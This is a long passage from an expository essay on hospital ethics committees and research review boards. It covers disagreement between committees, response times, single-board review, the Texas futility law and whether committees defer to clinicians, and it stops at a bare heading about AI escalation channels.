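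A committee can defend a conflicting recommendation only if it gives its reasons. In an article by Kusterbeck for Relias Media, an ethicist named Turner says that conflicting recommendations are not necessarily an ethical concern, provided that consultants are open about the sources of their disagreement. Someone who reads both sets of reasons can tell a difference in values from a mistake about the law. This was impossible for the herbal medicine trial, because the minutes of the committees that rejected it looked much like those of the committees that asked for changes. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that such committees may be acting on intuition. An applicant can't respond to an unexplained intuition, and another committee can't learn from it, even if it is sound.

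When a single board reviews a study for all the hospitals involved, they don't receive contradictory instructions. Britain already does this, but the answer still depends on which board gets the application. Gale and colleagues point out that using a single board largely hides this inconsistency, because nobody sees what the other boards would have decided.

Variation also affects researchers and participants unequally. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a refusal is unjustified to resubmit to another committee with a detailed defense, as the Health Research Authority's guidance allows. If a researcher sent the neonatal trial to one of the 12 committees at random and, after a refusal, to another, both would refuse about one time in 22, assuming the second committee judged independently. But a participant whom a stricter committee would have protected better has no similar way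 to challenge an approval, and probably never learns that another committee would have refused.

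## How long an answer takes

A researcher who takes a refused study to a second committee has to wait again. Anyone who refers a moral case waits for a response, then for the work on the case, and then for a final decision, and these waits can differ greatly in length. In the invented case of the retired bus driver, the consultant might have phoned the nurse back within minutes and spent two days on interviews and the family meeting. The decision about the ventilator still had to wait another week, because it would have been worse without a clearer prognosis.

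### Getting someone to respond

Professional guidance on speed is vague. The standard that accompanies the American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) calls for timely access to consultation when there is no emergency, but only "as feasible" in urgent cases, when patients have the least time.

Hospitals set more definite targets for themselves. The VA suggests response times for its hospitals, and Kusterbeck collected others from ethicists at Johns Hopkins Hospital and WMed Health, part of Western Michigan University's medical school. National Jewish Health, a Denver hospital, gives the terms of its volunteer consultation service on its *Ethics Resource Committee* web page.

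| Service | Who responds | Target for a first response |
|---|---|---|
| WMed Health | One of three ethicists who take turns on call | One hour, at any time |
| Johns Hopkins Hospital | The team leader on call | 15 minutes |
| VA hospitals | An ethics consultant | One business day, or the same day if urgent |
| National Jewish Health | A volunteer committee member | 48 hours on weekdays, up to 72 hours from a Friday |

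Parker Crutchfield, an ethicist at WMed, says that he and his colleagues usually respond within three minutes. He thinks a 24-hour standard is too slow, because a confused patient may be trying to leave the hospital, or staff may be about to discharge a frail patient to an unsafe place. Ethicists reported these times for their own services, so actual times may be longer. The targets differ because a page at WMed goes straight to the mobile phone of someone whose job is to answer it, while a request at National Jewish Health goes through an online form to volunteers who do not call back at weekends.

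Measured times are harder to find. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* covers 24 German cases. With two exceptions, the ethics consultant met a member of the treating team within 24 hours of the request. The median time from that meeting to a recommendation was one day, and the longest was seven. But two patients died before the first meeting, and a third discharged himself against medical advice before the consultation. The department also had an advantage that many hospitals lack, a regular weekly conversation between the consultant and a senior physician, which led to 18 of the 24 requests.

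These figures exclude the time before anyone requests a consultation, which can be much longer. Even under Kaohsiung's mandate, neurological patients spent an average of 12 days in intensive care before their consultation, so a faster response would have done little for them.

### The hours a case takes

The VA estimates that even a straightforward consultation takes several person-hours. A complex one, especially if it is the first of its kind, may take 20 or more person-hours over a week or longer. The number of person-hours depends largely on how many people take part. Fox and colleagues found that the typical American service uses four people per case. If all four attend a one-hour meeting, that takes four person-hours, not counting time spent reading the patient's chart.

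The 330 hospitals in the Health Care Ethics USA benchmarking project reported 9,759 consultations and about 66 full-time posts in ethics services. At 2,000 working hours a year per post, a rough estimate is nearly 14 paid hours per consultation. The true figure could be lower, because people in these posts may also teach and write policy, or higher, because many consultants do the work unpaid.

Small hospitals would struggle to find 20 hours for a complex case. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* reports that the entire ethics program averages 5.6 person-hours a week at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, compared with 104 at those with 500 or more. One such case would take more than three weeks of the smaller program's time. Most people involved at hospitals that small give the program less than an hour a week, so the case may also have to wait until they are free. Johns Hopkins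 has more staff, and Mark Hughes, who teaches bioethics there, says that most meetings happen within two days. He rarely sees a case that needs one within hours.

### A consultant first, a committee for some cases

A committee that meets once a month cannot respond to an urgent call at night. Hospitals that want both quick replies and a wide range of views can handle cases in two stages. An on-call consultant takes every request, deals with the simple and urgent ones, and refers a few to a team or the full committee.

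Under its *Process for Clinical Ethics Consultations* (2023), Loma Linda University Medical Center in California keeps a consultant on call at all hours. Staff get the consultant's name from the page operator and make contact directly. A consultant who is a fellow, or trainee, must talk to a supervising ethicist before finishing the report. The fellow can therefore reply to the caller quickly, and the supervisor still has a say in the written advice.

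The VA advises its services to choose the form of consultation case by case. It considers a single consultant suitable only for the most straightforward cases, and only if the consultant is highly proficient. The full committee is more useful when a case might set a precedent or end up in court or in the news. Small teams handle most cases in between, and they can divide the work. For example, one member can visit the patient and report back to the others.

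Few American hospitals have this choice. Fox and colleagues found that only about a fifth used all three forms, while 12% took every case to the full committee. Hospitals are moving toward the quickest form, a single consultant. The share that generally use one rose from 9% to 18.6% between the two national surveys, and single consultants now handle nearly half of the cases in hospitals with at least 400 beds.

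Two-stage handling gives a great deal of power to the person who answers the phone. If she mistakes a hard case for a simple one, the committee may never hear about it. The same problem arises one step earlier when a doctor never calls. The VA recommends that consultants who work alone review their completed cases with colleagues, which would catch some of these mistakes. A committee could also read a random sample of the cases that never reached it.

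During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals feared having too few ventilators, and no consultation service could have held a family meeting for every patient who might need one. Many American states and hospitals planned instead for small triage teams, with no part in the patients' care, to rank patients by criteria chosen beforehand. Most of the moral argument would therefore take place before any patient arrived. This approach was quick, but it left little room for the individual facts a consultant looks for, and any mistake in the criteria would affect everyone. In 2020 disability advocates filed federal complaints about several states' plans, arguing that the criteria discriminated against disabled people.

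### Approval for research

Research review boards also sort their work, but by risk and before anyone examines the details. Under US federal rules, some low-risk research, such as many anonymous surveys of adults, is exempt from board review. Institutions usually have someone other than the researcher confirm the exemption. Research that carries minimal risk and fits a published list, such as taking a small blood sample from healthy adults, can get expedited review from the chair or an experienced member. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

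British research ethics committees have 60 days to give an opinion. In 2012 and 2013, 24 committees took about 33 days on average (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016, *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*). But the clock stops when a committee asks for changes and restarts when the researcher resubmits. If a committee takes 28 days to request changes, the researcher takes 40 days to make them, and the committee approves the new version in five, the official time is 33 days, but the researcher has waited 73.

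Stopping the clock matters because committees often ask for changes. In 2015, 71% of applications to full meetings received a provisional opinion, and 99.9% of those were later approved. Since nearly all the problems were fixable, the Health Research Authority tested whether ethics officers could resolve them before the meeting. It assigned three officers to six English committees. The officers read each application, contacted the applicant and tried to agree on solutions, hoping the committee would then approve the study with conditions. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compared these six committees with 18 similar ones that worked as usual.

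| | Before (May–November 2012) | With ethics officers (May–November 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional opinions, 6 committees with officers | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Provisional opinions, 18 comparison committees | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Average days to decision, 6 committees with officers | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| Average days to decision, 18 comparison committees | 32.6 | 32.9 |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The officers had failed to discuss the application with the applicant before the meeting in 31 of the 100 cases with full records. Applicants also couldn't change their documents before the committee had seen them. Officers found nothing likely to prevent approval in 22 applications, but the committees still asked for changes to 12 of them. In one letter, a committee gave a provisional opinion because of small points, including that it wanted the information sheet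 in a "less Americanised format". Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that committees see a list of faults as proof of their own diligence.

The Authority did not assign officers at random. Dixon-Woods and colleagues had also planned the study to detect a fall in provisional opinions from 70% to 50%, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the most likely explanation for the result also applies to on-call ethics consultants. A first reviewer saves time only if the people at the second stage are willing to rely on that reviewer's work, because otherwise they repeat the review and the extra stage adds work.

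### One board for many hospitals

A study that runs at 14 hospitals may need approval from 14 boards, all reviewing the same plan. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* lists complaints that these reviews are repetitive, expensive and sometimes contradictory. In 2011, American regulators began revising the Common Rule, the regulation that most federal agencies apply to research on people. Since January 2020, the revised rule has required American institutions taking part in the same federally funded study to rely on a single board for the work done in the United States. This requirement does not apply where another law, including tribal law, requires more than one board, or where the responsible federal agency decides that a single board would be unsuitable.

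The argument for the change is moral as well as practical. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* describes a 2010 editorial in which Jerry Menikoff argued that having several boards review one study diffuses responsibility and may expose participants to undue risk. Each board can assume that another has checked the study's dangers, while a single board is clearly responsible for checking them itself.

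It is less clear that studies now start sooner. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* follows one observational study of brain injury through review in many countries. The median wait for approval was 114 days. It was 50 days where a local board could approve the study for its own hospital, and 138 days where the study needed central approval. After many of the central approvals, other hospitals still had to seek their own further review. But even where one approval covered every hospital in the country, the median was 98 days. These figures compare countries with different systems, so they can't show what would happen if one country switched. A median per hospital also doesn't reflect that one central approval opens many hospitals at once.

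Board review is often a small part of the delay. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports how long 14 American sites took to start one study. On average, they took 45 days to submit the application after receiving the documents, 14 days to get approval, and 30 more days to begin. Even with instant approval, they would have needed about 75 days. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* found that contracts also delay large heart trials. About half of the sites had regulatory approval before they had a signed contract, and these sites needed a median of 46 more days to get one.

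*ACTIV trials* draws lessons from a group of large US trials of COVID-19 treatments, which had to use a single review board. Many hospitals added their own reviews, including some by local boards, and checks on resources, competing studies and advertising. Hospitals that had no agreement to rely on the outside board also had to sign one. The government announced an exception to the single-board rule in October 2020, after the trials had set up the process.

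Indian hospitals still mostly review multi-centre trials separately. Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, surveyed 106 researchers and 136 ethics committee members with experience of such trials. Only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the committee members wanted to keep the present system. Researchers most often preferred to let one hospital's committee lead the review (30%), while committee members most often preferred a joint meeting with representatives from every hospital (32%), which would keep them involved in the decision. Another 22% of researchers and 16% of committee members preferred a national or regional committee.

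Noronha and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so people with strong views about ethics review are probably overrepresented. Most of them also work for the Indian Council of Medical Research, which has drafted guidelines for single review. The respondents' worries are still informative. More than half in each group pointed out that the hospital's own committee would have to monitor a trial it had not been fully involved in approving.

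A single board also hides the kind of disagreement that the neonatal feeding trial exposed. If one of the trial's 12 test committees, picked at random, had decided for every hospital, there would have been a three in four chance that all the hospitals could use opt-out consent and a one in four chance that none could. Either way, the hospitals could not have told from the decision alone whether it was right.

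### What happens while people wait

During a dispute over life support, hospitals normally continue treatment because nobody can reverse a death, and this can go on for a long time. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, draft guidance from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, describes what should happen if a consultation ends without agreement. The parties should first ask who has the authority to decide. If that is unclear, they should use the hospital's procedure for settling disputes and go to court only as a last resort. Treatment usually continues through all of these steps, although a Texas law lets doctors stop it after a set notice period.

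This delay harms the patient if he would have refused the treatment, since he spends each extra day on machines he didn't want. It also burdens the nurses who care for him and may harm another patient who needs the bed. But if his family is right that he would want the treatment, the delay protects him from an irreversible mistake. Sometimes a patient accepts a delay, as in ASBH's example of a dying woman who can decide for herself and wants to stop treatment, but agrees to wait because her family isn't ready.

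A research study doesn't start while the committee is deciding, so the people who would have joined are safe from its risks. Investigators lose time and have to keep paying salaries. Future patients may lose more, because they would benefit from the results, but they can't complain to the committee since nobody knows yet who they are. Delay can also leave current patients at risk. While committees considered the neonatal trial, doctors went on using both feeding practices, and nobody was finding out which was more dangerous.

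These rules also affect how hard each side will push for an answer. A researcher wants a decision quickly because she can't start without one. A family that wants treatment to continue gets it for as long as the dispute lasts, so the doctors have to press for a decision.

In some cases, there is no safe way to wait for an answer. When Crutchfield's confused patient wants to go home, keeping him overnight may mean detaining a man who has the right to leave. If the staff let him go, he may come to harm before anyone has worked out whether he understood the risk. A consultant who calls back in 15 minutes is unlikely to settle that question, but she can help the doctor decide what to do that night. If the service replies the next morning, whoever is on the ward has to decide without its help.

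## Whether committees defer to clinicians

Clinicians are usually the ones who need help on the ward at night, so ethics consultants usually hear about a case from them first. If consultants then tend to agree with clinicians, the clinicians may be right, or hearing from them first may have influenced the consultants. Deference means siding with the treating team because of its standing, beyond what the facts of the case support. Suppose the neurologist had examined the retired bus driver while he was not sedated and was sure he would never wake. A consultant who accepted this would be relying on evidence. If she also accepted the attending physician's view that ten more days on the ventilator were worth nothing to the man or his wife, only because the physician was senior, she would be deferring. Her written advice could be the same whether or not she deferred.

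### Who frames the question and who supplies the facts

Where researchers have counted requests, physicians make most of them, so they usually give the first description of the problem. *Reflecting on the Reasons Pros and Cons Coercive Measures for Patients* describes the ethics service shared by the university hospital and the psychiatric hospital in Basel. Patients and relatives may ask for a meeting, but clinical staff request most of them, and the aim is then to reconsider or improve the treatment plan. Patients and relatives tend to want to be heard, to get advice on their options, and to have help making clinicians understand them. Even a fair meeting about the treatment plan can therefore leave out the question the patient would have asked.

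The request can also contain a judgment about who is mistaken. Annas and Grodin write in the AMA Journal of Ethics that hospitals are most likely to call an ethics service when a patient has no family available, or when the family demands treatment that clinicians no longer believe in. They see such demands as mostly a communication problem, "compounded by unrealistic expectations" in the family. They have long experience of these disputes and may be right about most of them, but a consultant who starts from this description has already assumed that the family is mistaken. The bus driver's nurse made the same assumption when she said his wife was in denial. The VA's method guards against it by having the consultant restate the request.

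Clinicians also supply most of the facts. An ethics consultant can ask a wife what her husband used to say, but has to ask the doctors about his chances of waking, and a consultant without medical training can't easily tell a firm prognosis from a guess. Asking a second doctor helps, though a colleague from the same unit may have picked up the same view. An attending physician can also refuse to explain himself. In one teaching case, an ethics committee asks a Dr. Hunter to appear and discuss his possible conflicts of interest. He declines because he never requested the consultation, and adds that even if he had, he would have no duty to tell the family about a recommendation he disagreed with.

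### Who sits on the committee and who employs its members

In the 1999–2000 national survey by Fox, Myers and Pearlman, 34% of the people who did ethics consultation were physicians and 31% were nurses, the two professions that make up most treating teams. These consultants can agree with the team without any wish to please it. An intensive-care doctor who has watched many patients die slowly on ventilators may side with a colleague who wants to stop ventilation, because both have seen the same things. The family hasn't seen them, and may reasonably wonder whether a consultant from another background would have reached the same view.

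Clinician members also make a committee harder to mislead. Another doctor is the member most likely to notice that a prognosis is too gloomy, and a nurse may know that the patient squeezes his wife's hand at night. Without them, the committee would have to rely more on the attending's account, so replacing them with lay members could increase deference on medical facts while reducing it on values.

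Hospitals choose who sits on their ethics committees, so even an independent-minded community member owes her seat to the hospital. Fort Worth Report's *Hospital ethics committees intervene when patients and providers disagree* (2021) explains that a hospital's bylaws set up the committee and that a designated leader, such as the chief of staff, then invites employees and members of the community. People can also ask to join. David Capper, who chairs the committee at Medical City Fort Worth, says the main requirement is a real interest in the work.

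A hospital's interests don't always match those of its doctors. When the doctors want to stop life support and the family doesn't, the hospital may want to free the bed, or it may want above all to avoid a lawsuit. Pope (2016), in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, writes that clinicians in the United States usually give in to the family, often against their own judgment, because they fear legal trouble and don't want to cause a death without consent. Working for the hospital can therefore push a consultant toward the family as well as away from it.

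Annas and Grodin recall that a committee of the American Hospital Association once recommended at least three lawyers for every ethics committee, one to represent the hospital, one to represent the ethics committee, and one to give neutral advice. Its drafters recognized that a hospital and its ethics committee can have different interests, but they included no lawyer for the patient. Annas and Grodin are glad that the idea failed, because they want ethics committees to leave legal risk to the hospital's legal team.

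### Who has to act on the advice

Ethics consultants depend on the treating team both to follow their advice and to call them again. Will Schupmann, a doctoral student in sociology at UCLA, interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021 about how they win acceptance. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations* reports his main findings. One ethicist considered taking a concern to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician might not call ethics in future. A department chair had told staff never to call ethics. Another ethicist begins consultations by reassuring the team that physicians still make the final decision. Ethicists without medical training find it harder to persuade doctors, and one usually asks a clinician colleague to deliver the recommendations.

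Other ethicists in the study received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to them. Some hospital lawyers routinely brought in ethicists when a clinician asked for legal guidance. Elsewhere, physicians tended to follow risk managers or the surrogate over the ethicist. So consultants are not always subordinate to doctors.

Schupmann's 31 interviews, all with ethicists, can't show how often ethicists soften their recommendations. But people have little reason to invent stories about holding back for fear of losing influence, so it is safe to conclude that some ethicists hold back. An attending physician may call the service twenty more times, while the patient's wife will probably never call again. If the consultant confronts the physician over this patient, she may lose later cases in which she could have done more good. Each decision to hold back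 can be sensible, but together they favor attending physicians.

Relias Media's *Ethicists' recommendations aren't always accepted* suggests that ethicists remind clinicians that their role is typically advisory, and tell patients that the consultant is an impartial third party. Both statements may be true, but families are unlikely to know that the consultant depends on the patient's doctor for future work.

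Neutrality would not solve this problem, since a consultant who takes no side leaves the result to whoever has more power in the meeting. The profession hasn't agreed on neutrality either. Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018), in *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, find no consensus even on whether consultants may express personal opinions.

Hauschildt and De Vries (2020), in *Reinforcing medical authority*, examined records of ethics consultations at a large American hospital. Most cases were disagreements about treatment between clinicians and patients or their surrogates, and few were novel moral dilemmas. Consultants usually tried to improve communication. When the disagreement persisted, their proposed solutions mostly rested on technical clinical judgments, which reinforced the physicians' authority.

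This is the most direct evidence of the consultants' tendency, but it can be read in two ways. If a wife asks for a drug that can't work on her husband's infection, the answer should rest on clinical judgment. If she asks for ten more days on a ventilator that will certainly keep him alive that long, whether those days are worth having is a value judgment that medicine can't settle, and an answer in clinical language hides the fact that somebody made it. The records also come from one hospital and show the reasons consultants wrote down, which may differ from their actual reasons.

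### Two opposite complaints

The suspicion that committees side with doctors long predates these studies. Bernard Lo, a physician, warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987 that a committee can reach agreement for bad reasons. Its members may rely on secondhand information, the patient may have no part in the meeting, and the wish to agree can silence doubts, which psychologists call groupthink. Susan Wolf, a law professor, argued in *Ethics Committees and Due Process* (1991) that committees had gained power over patients without giving them the protections people normally get when someone else decides about their rights, such as notice and a chance to be heard. Annas and Grodin, who have both served on such committees, conclude that committees have had no measurable role in improving end-of-life care or reducing conflict over it. They find cases especially difficult when patients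 are poor, friendless or culturally different from the staff, and these patients are also the least able to contest a committee's view.

Mark Siegler, a physician at the University of Chicago, had the opposite complaint, that committees interfere with doctors too much. In *Ethics Committees: Decisions by Bureaucracy* (1986), he objected that they take decisions away from the patient, the family and the doctor, who know the situation and have to live with the result. Some physicians still avoid committees for this reason.

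Both complaints can be right because they concern different cases. Siegler's is strongest when the doctor and patient agree and a committee gets in their way, as hospital abortion committees could before 1973. Lo's and Wolf's are strongest when the doctor and family disagree and the committee sides with the doctor.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. Notices, hearings and written reasons would protect a family in a dispute, but they would also add to the bureaucracy Siegler disliked. A hospital could limit these protections to cases in which the committee's finding can override someone. That would not help a patient whose children and doctors agree on something she would have refused, but it would apply the protections where the committee has the most power. Texas is the test case because a committee there can override a family.

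### How the Texas process works

Most American states have laws that excuse doctors from providing futile treatment, but "futile" is ambiguous enough for families to fight over it in court. The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gave hospitals another option. *Medical futility in Texas* identifies three elements of the Act whose combination is unique in the United States: a time limit, mandatory consultation with an ethics committee, and probable legal immunity for clinicians at the end of the process.

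The act doesn't define futility. Kapottos and Youngner, in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law*, say this is deliberate, because it leaves each decision to the hospital's process. Pope explains that doctors can sometimes show that a treatment can't have its intended physical effect, but whether a small chance of survival is worth pursuing depends on values. Pope adds that years of debate had produced no agreed definition by the mid-1990s, so many institutions stopped trying to define futility and relied on procedure instead.

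Under the 1999 act, the process began when an attending physician refused to carry out a patient's or surrogate's treatment decision. An "ethics or medical committee" that did not include the attending then had to review the refusal, and life support continued during the review. The family had at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, could attend, and was entitled to a written explanation of the decision.

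If the committee agreed with the attending that life support was inappropriate, the hospital had to help look for another doctor or hospital willing to provide it, and the patient paid for the transfer. The doctors no longer had to continue life support ten days after the written decision. The family could ask a judge for more time, but the judge could grant it only on finding a reasonable expectation that a willing provider would be found. The judge did not rule on whether the committee had been right, so the family's chance of getting more time depended on the prospect of finding another provider, however strong or weak its argument against the committee's decision.

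By 2023, virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions had expressed frustration with the act, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increases hospital notice before removing patients from life support* (2023) reports that hospital representatives and patient advocates worked out a compromise in more than a dozen meetings. The Texas Legislature passed it by a wide margin, and it took effect that September.

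| | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Any patient | Only those who cannot decide or cannot communicate |
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Family's part in the meeting | May attend | May also bring close relatives and up to four others, such as a lawyer or doctor, and answer the doctors' case |
| Who is present while the committee deliberates | Not specified | Neither the family nor the treating clinicians |
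| Criteria | None | Five listed factors, and no judgment on the patient's quality of life |
| Treatment after a decision against the family | 10 days | 25 days |
| What a judge may ask | Whether a willing provider is likely to appear | The same |

The rule about deliberation deals most directly with deference. The old text barred the attending physician from being a member but not from staying in the room, where he could have responded to members' doubts with nobody there to rebut him. The Texas Hospital Association's *HB 3162 Explainer* (2023) describes another change that favors families. If another hospital would be more likely to accept the patient after a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) or the placement of a feeding tube, the first hospital must usually perform the procedure if the surrogate consents. The 25-day period starts only after the procedure.

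The criteria give the committee limited help. It must consider whether treatment will prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, make other life-threatening problems worse, fit the prevailing standard of care, or go against the patient's documented wishes. Doctors will be the main source of information on the first four. The first also includes the dispute that the committee is supposed to settle. If a man could live for three months on a ventilator but never leave it, his doctors may think the ventilator would only prolong his dying, while his wife thinks it would extend his life. Under the act, a decision based on any of the five factors is not a judgment on quality of life, so a committee can side with the doctors and still comply.

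The hospital still chooses the committee. Nothing in the amendments requires a member from outside, or one who isn't a physician.

### How often hospitals use it

A survey of 409 Texas hospitals, covering 1999 to 2004, received usable answers from 197. Of these, 58 had used the process for specific patients, and 40 of those gave consistent figures, covering 256 cases. In 178 cases (70%), the committees agreed with the physicians that treatment was inappropriate. Doctors stopped life support against the family's wishes in only a small number of cases. In most cases, the patient died or moved elsewhere, or the family agreed, before the ten-day waiting period ended.

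Later counts are much lower. Lunsford (2014), a vice president of the Texas Hospital Association, wrote in an email that its surveys had found two cases in 2009, one in 2010 and 21 in 2011. The 2011 patients had an average hospital stay of 37.7 days, and their families got an average of 7.9 days' notice of the meeting; the act then required at least 48 hours. The jump from one case to 21 probably has more to do with which hospitals answered than with a real increase in cases. The email doesn't include how often committees agreed with the doctors.

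Hospitals now have to report each case to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) says that the agency received no reports from September through December 2023. There may still have been cases, because a hospital has 180 days after notifying the family to file its report. Even for a case on the first day of the new rules, the report was not due until the end of February 2024.

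A larger problem is that hospitals don't have to report what the committee decided. They report whether it met, whether the patient died or moved, and whether doctors stopped life support after the 25 days. If doctors stopped life support, the committee must have agreed with them. If the patient died or moved before then, the state can't tell from the report what the committee decided, and most of the earlier cases ended that way. The state therefore won't be able to calculate an agreement rate like the 70% from the early survey, however many reports it receives. It will have the patients' race and insurance status, so it could notice if hospitals used the process mainly on uninsured patients, but it publishes those breakdowns only after collecting at least ten reports.

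### Whether the process is fair

Pope asks whether Texas's procedure for letting doctors stop life support without consent is fair. He takes no position on whether they should be able to do so. He judges the procedure by the constitutional idea of due process, without claiming that the law is unconstitutional, and concludes that the act is "far more efficient than it is fair". Like the President's Commission, he grants that courts are too slow and costly to be a good alternative.

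Pope's title calls the process "intramural", an objection the 2023 amendments did not resolve. The hospital's committee still decides disputes in which the hospital's doctors are one party. Families now have more notice, a better chance to speak and fuller reasons, but a fair hearing also needs a judge without ties to either side. Pope names Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal outside the hospital, as the other notable model. Doctors in Ontario generally can't refuse life support without consent, so they have to persuade the board when they think a surrogate is deciding wrongly.

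Stuart Pickell, a Fort Worth physician, defends the Texas act by comparing it with earlier practice. He told the Texas Medical Association that before ethics committees, "The doctor would just decide." He thinks committees have loosened the doctor's control by giving controversial decisions more time and space for discussion. *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003), an early account of the law, presents the committee process as a form of due process outside the courts. Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* traces the act to a consensus among health care providers, who wanted to foster dialogue and keep these disputes away from judges where possible. That origin may explain why the act suits hospitals.

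Pickell is right that a committee is better than one doctor deciding alone, but that may not have been the alternative in the kind of case the act covers. If Pope's description is accurate, doctors who disagreed with a determined family usually gave in because they feared a lawsuit. A process that ends in immunity removes that fear, so it strengthens the doctor's position even if the committee is careful. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the families were right, which the case counts can't show.

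Tinslee Lewis's case shows why a committee's independence matters. She was born in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and lived in intensive care at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. According to Fort Worth Report, her treatment team decided that she couldn't be saved, and in October 2019 the ethics committee voted unanimously to end life support. Her mother sued. According to The Texas Tribune, an appeals court ruled that Tinslee could stay on life support, she went home in April 2022, and she turned four in February 2023.

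The committee was unanimous, but that clearly didn't guarantee it was right about her future, just as the experts in the Quinlan case were badly wrong about how long Quinlan would live. This doesn't prove that the members deferred to the clinicians. A panel from another city might have read the same records and voted the same way, and the doctors may have been right that the treatment was hard on her. Her case is also a selected example, because when a hospital stops life support too early, the patient dies and nobody learns about the mistake. Known errors will therefore almost all be cases in which a family won more time.

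Some families now go to court before any committee is involved. In 2026, the parents of a two-year-old girl sued Texas Children's Hospital to prevent doctors from testing whether she was brain dead, according to WTOP's *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026). Once doctors in Texas declare a patient brain dead, the patient is legally dead and the hospital can withdraw life support.

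### What a high rate of agreement can show

It is tempting to read the 70% from the early Texas survey as a measure of deference. Suppose a committee sides with the doctors automatically in a share *d* of cases and judges the others on their merits. Suppose also that a fully independent panel would agree with the doctors in a share *q* of cases. The committee's overall rate of agreement, *A*, is then

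A = d + (1 − d) × q, which gives d = (A − q) / (1 − q)

With *A* at 70%, the answer depends entirely on *q*.

| Share of cases in which an independent panel would agree with the doctors | Share in which the committee must be deferring |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 57% |

The survey gives *A*, but nobody knows *q*. There are good reasons to expect *q* to be high. Pope notes that talking and mediation resolve almost all such disputes, so the ones that reach a Texas committee are the few in which doctors felt strongly enough to start a formal process against a family. Kapottos and Youngner complain that hospitals apply the law incompletely, which also suggests that doctors are selective about when to use it. Doctors who know the committee will learn which cases it accepts, so even a strict and independent committee could agree with them most of the time. Doctors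 may also be right in most of these disputes.

The same fact can also be used to argue for a lower *q*. If discussion settles the disputes in which the family misunderstood the prognosis, a larger share of the rest will be real conflicts of values, where an outsider has less reason to prefer the doctor's view.

The 70% figure counts against the crudest suspicion, that committees approve whatever doctors bring them, because in 78 of the 256 cases they apparently did not. But this evidence is weaker than it seems. Only 40 of the 409 hospitals provided usable counts, and a hospital whose committee had never disagreed with a doctor had little reason to say so.

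An outside review could estimate *q*. Researchers would collect records of disputes that went to a committee and remove the hospital's name, the attending's recommendation and the committee's decision. Panels at other hospitals, with some members who aren't clinicians, would then say what they would have advised. Each case would need at least two outside panels. Committees that review the same research proposal often disagree, so a difference from one panel wouldn't be enough to suggest that a hospital's committee was biased.

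Deference would make hospital committees back the doctors more often than outside panels do. If the committees backed the doctors in 70 of 100 cases and the two outside panels did so in 69 and 71, there would be no sign of deference, even if the committees and panels disagreed about many individual patients. If the outside panels backed the doctors in 50 and 52, the formula would put deference at around 40%.

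Blind review is limited, though, because clinicians wrote the records, and an outside panel would repeat any mistake or slant in them. The panel could detect that a committee had deferred to the attending physician's values, but not that it had accepted an overconfident prognosis. Separate interviews with the family and a second neurological examination would help, but they would have to take place while the patient was still alive.

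An experiment with written cases would be cheaper. Half the committees would read that the attending wants to stop treatment, and the other half would read the same case with an attending who wants to continue. Any difference in their advice would come from the doctor's opinion. Some of that influence would be legitimate, since a doctor at the bedside may have noticed something the written case leaves out. But if the two groups disagreed about whether a life on a ventilator was worth prolonging, even though the prognosis was identical, that would be hard to explain as anything except deference.

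Transferred patients could provide a third kind of evidence, because another hospital continued treatment that the first committee had called inappropriate. If many of them later went home, the first committees would have been accepting prognoses that were too pessimistic. Hospitals report the transfer to the state but not what happened to the patient afterward.

### Boards that review their employer's research

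Research review boards raise the same worry, and the institution has more money at stake. A university's board reviews studies that bring the university grants and prestige, and many of its members are colleagues of the investigators. Review by colleagues was intended from the start, since the 1966 policy relied on an investigator's associates.

Federal rules limit the problem. A board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it, except to provide information. But one person can fill both the nonscientist and outsider roles, the institution appoints that person, and the board can hold a valid meeting without an unaffiliated member if a majority attends, including a nonscientist. The conflict rule covers members' individual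 interests but not the interest they all share in their employer's success.

A hospital rarely loses a contract because of its ethics committee's advice, but a university may lose a large grant if its review board refuses a study. The university also has a reason to want strict review, because regulators can suspend its research if the board is careless. These opposing pressures may help explain why boards ask for many small changes but refuse few studies. High approval rates don't prove capture any more than the Texas figure does, because investigators revise their applications until the board accepts them.

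Sending a study to an outside board removes the tie to the employer but can make the board financially dependent on the sponsor. Commercial boards charge fees for reviews, and a sponsor who dislikes a decision can take the next study to another board. Ethics consultants have a similar problem, because an attending physician who dislikes their advice may stop consulting them.

In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, sent three commercial boards an invented study of a gel for use in abdominal surgery. Two refused it and one approved it. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, and the boards that refused had the same financial incentive as the one that approved. But the investigators could identify the approval as a failure without guessing at the board's motives, because they had written a proposal that no careful board should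 have passed.

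## What an AI escalation channel should copy, change or avoid

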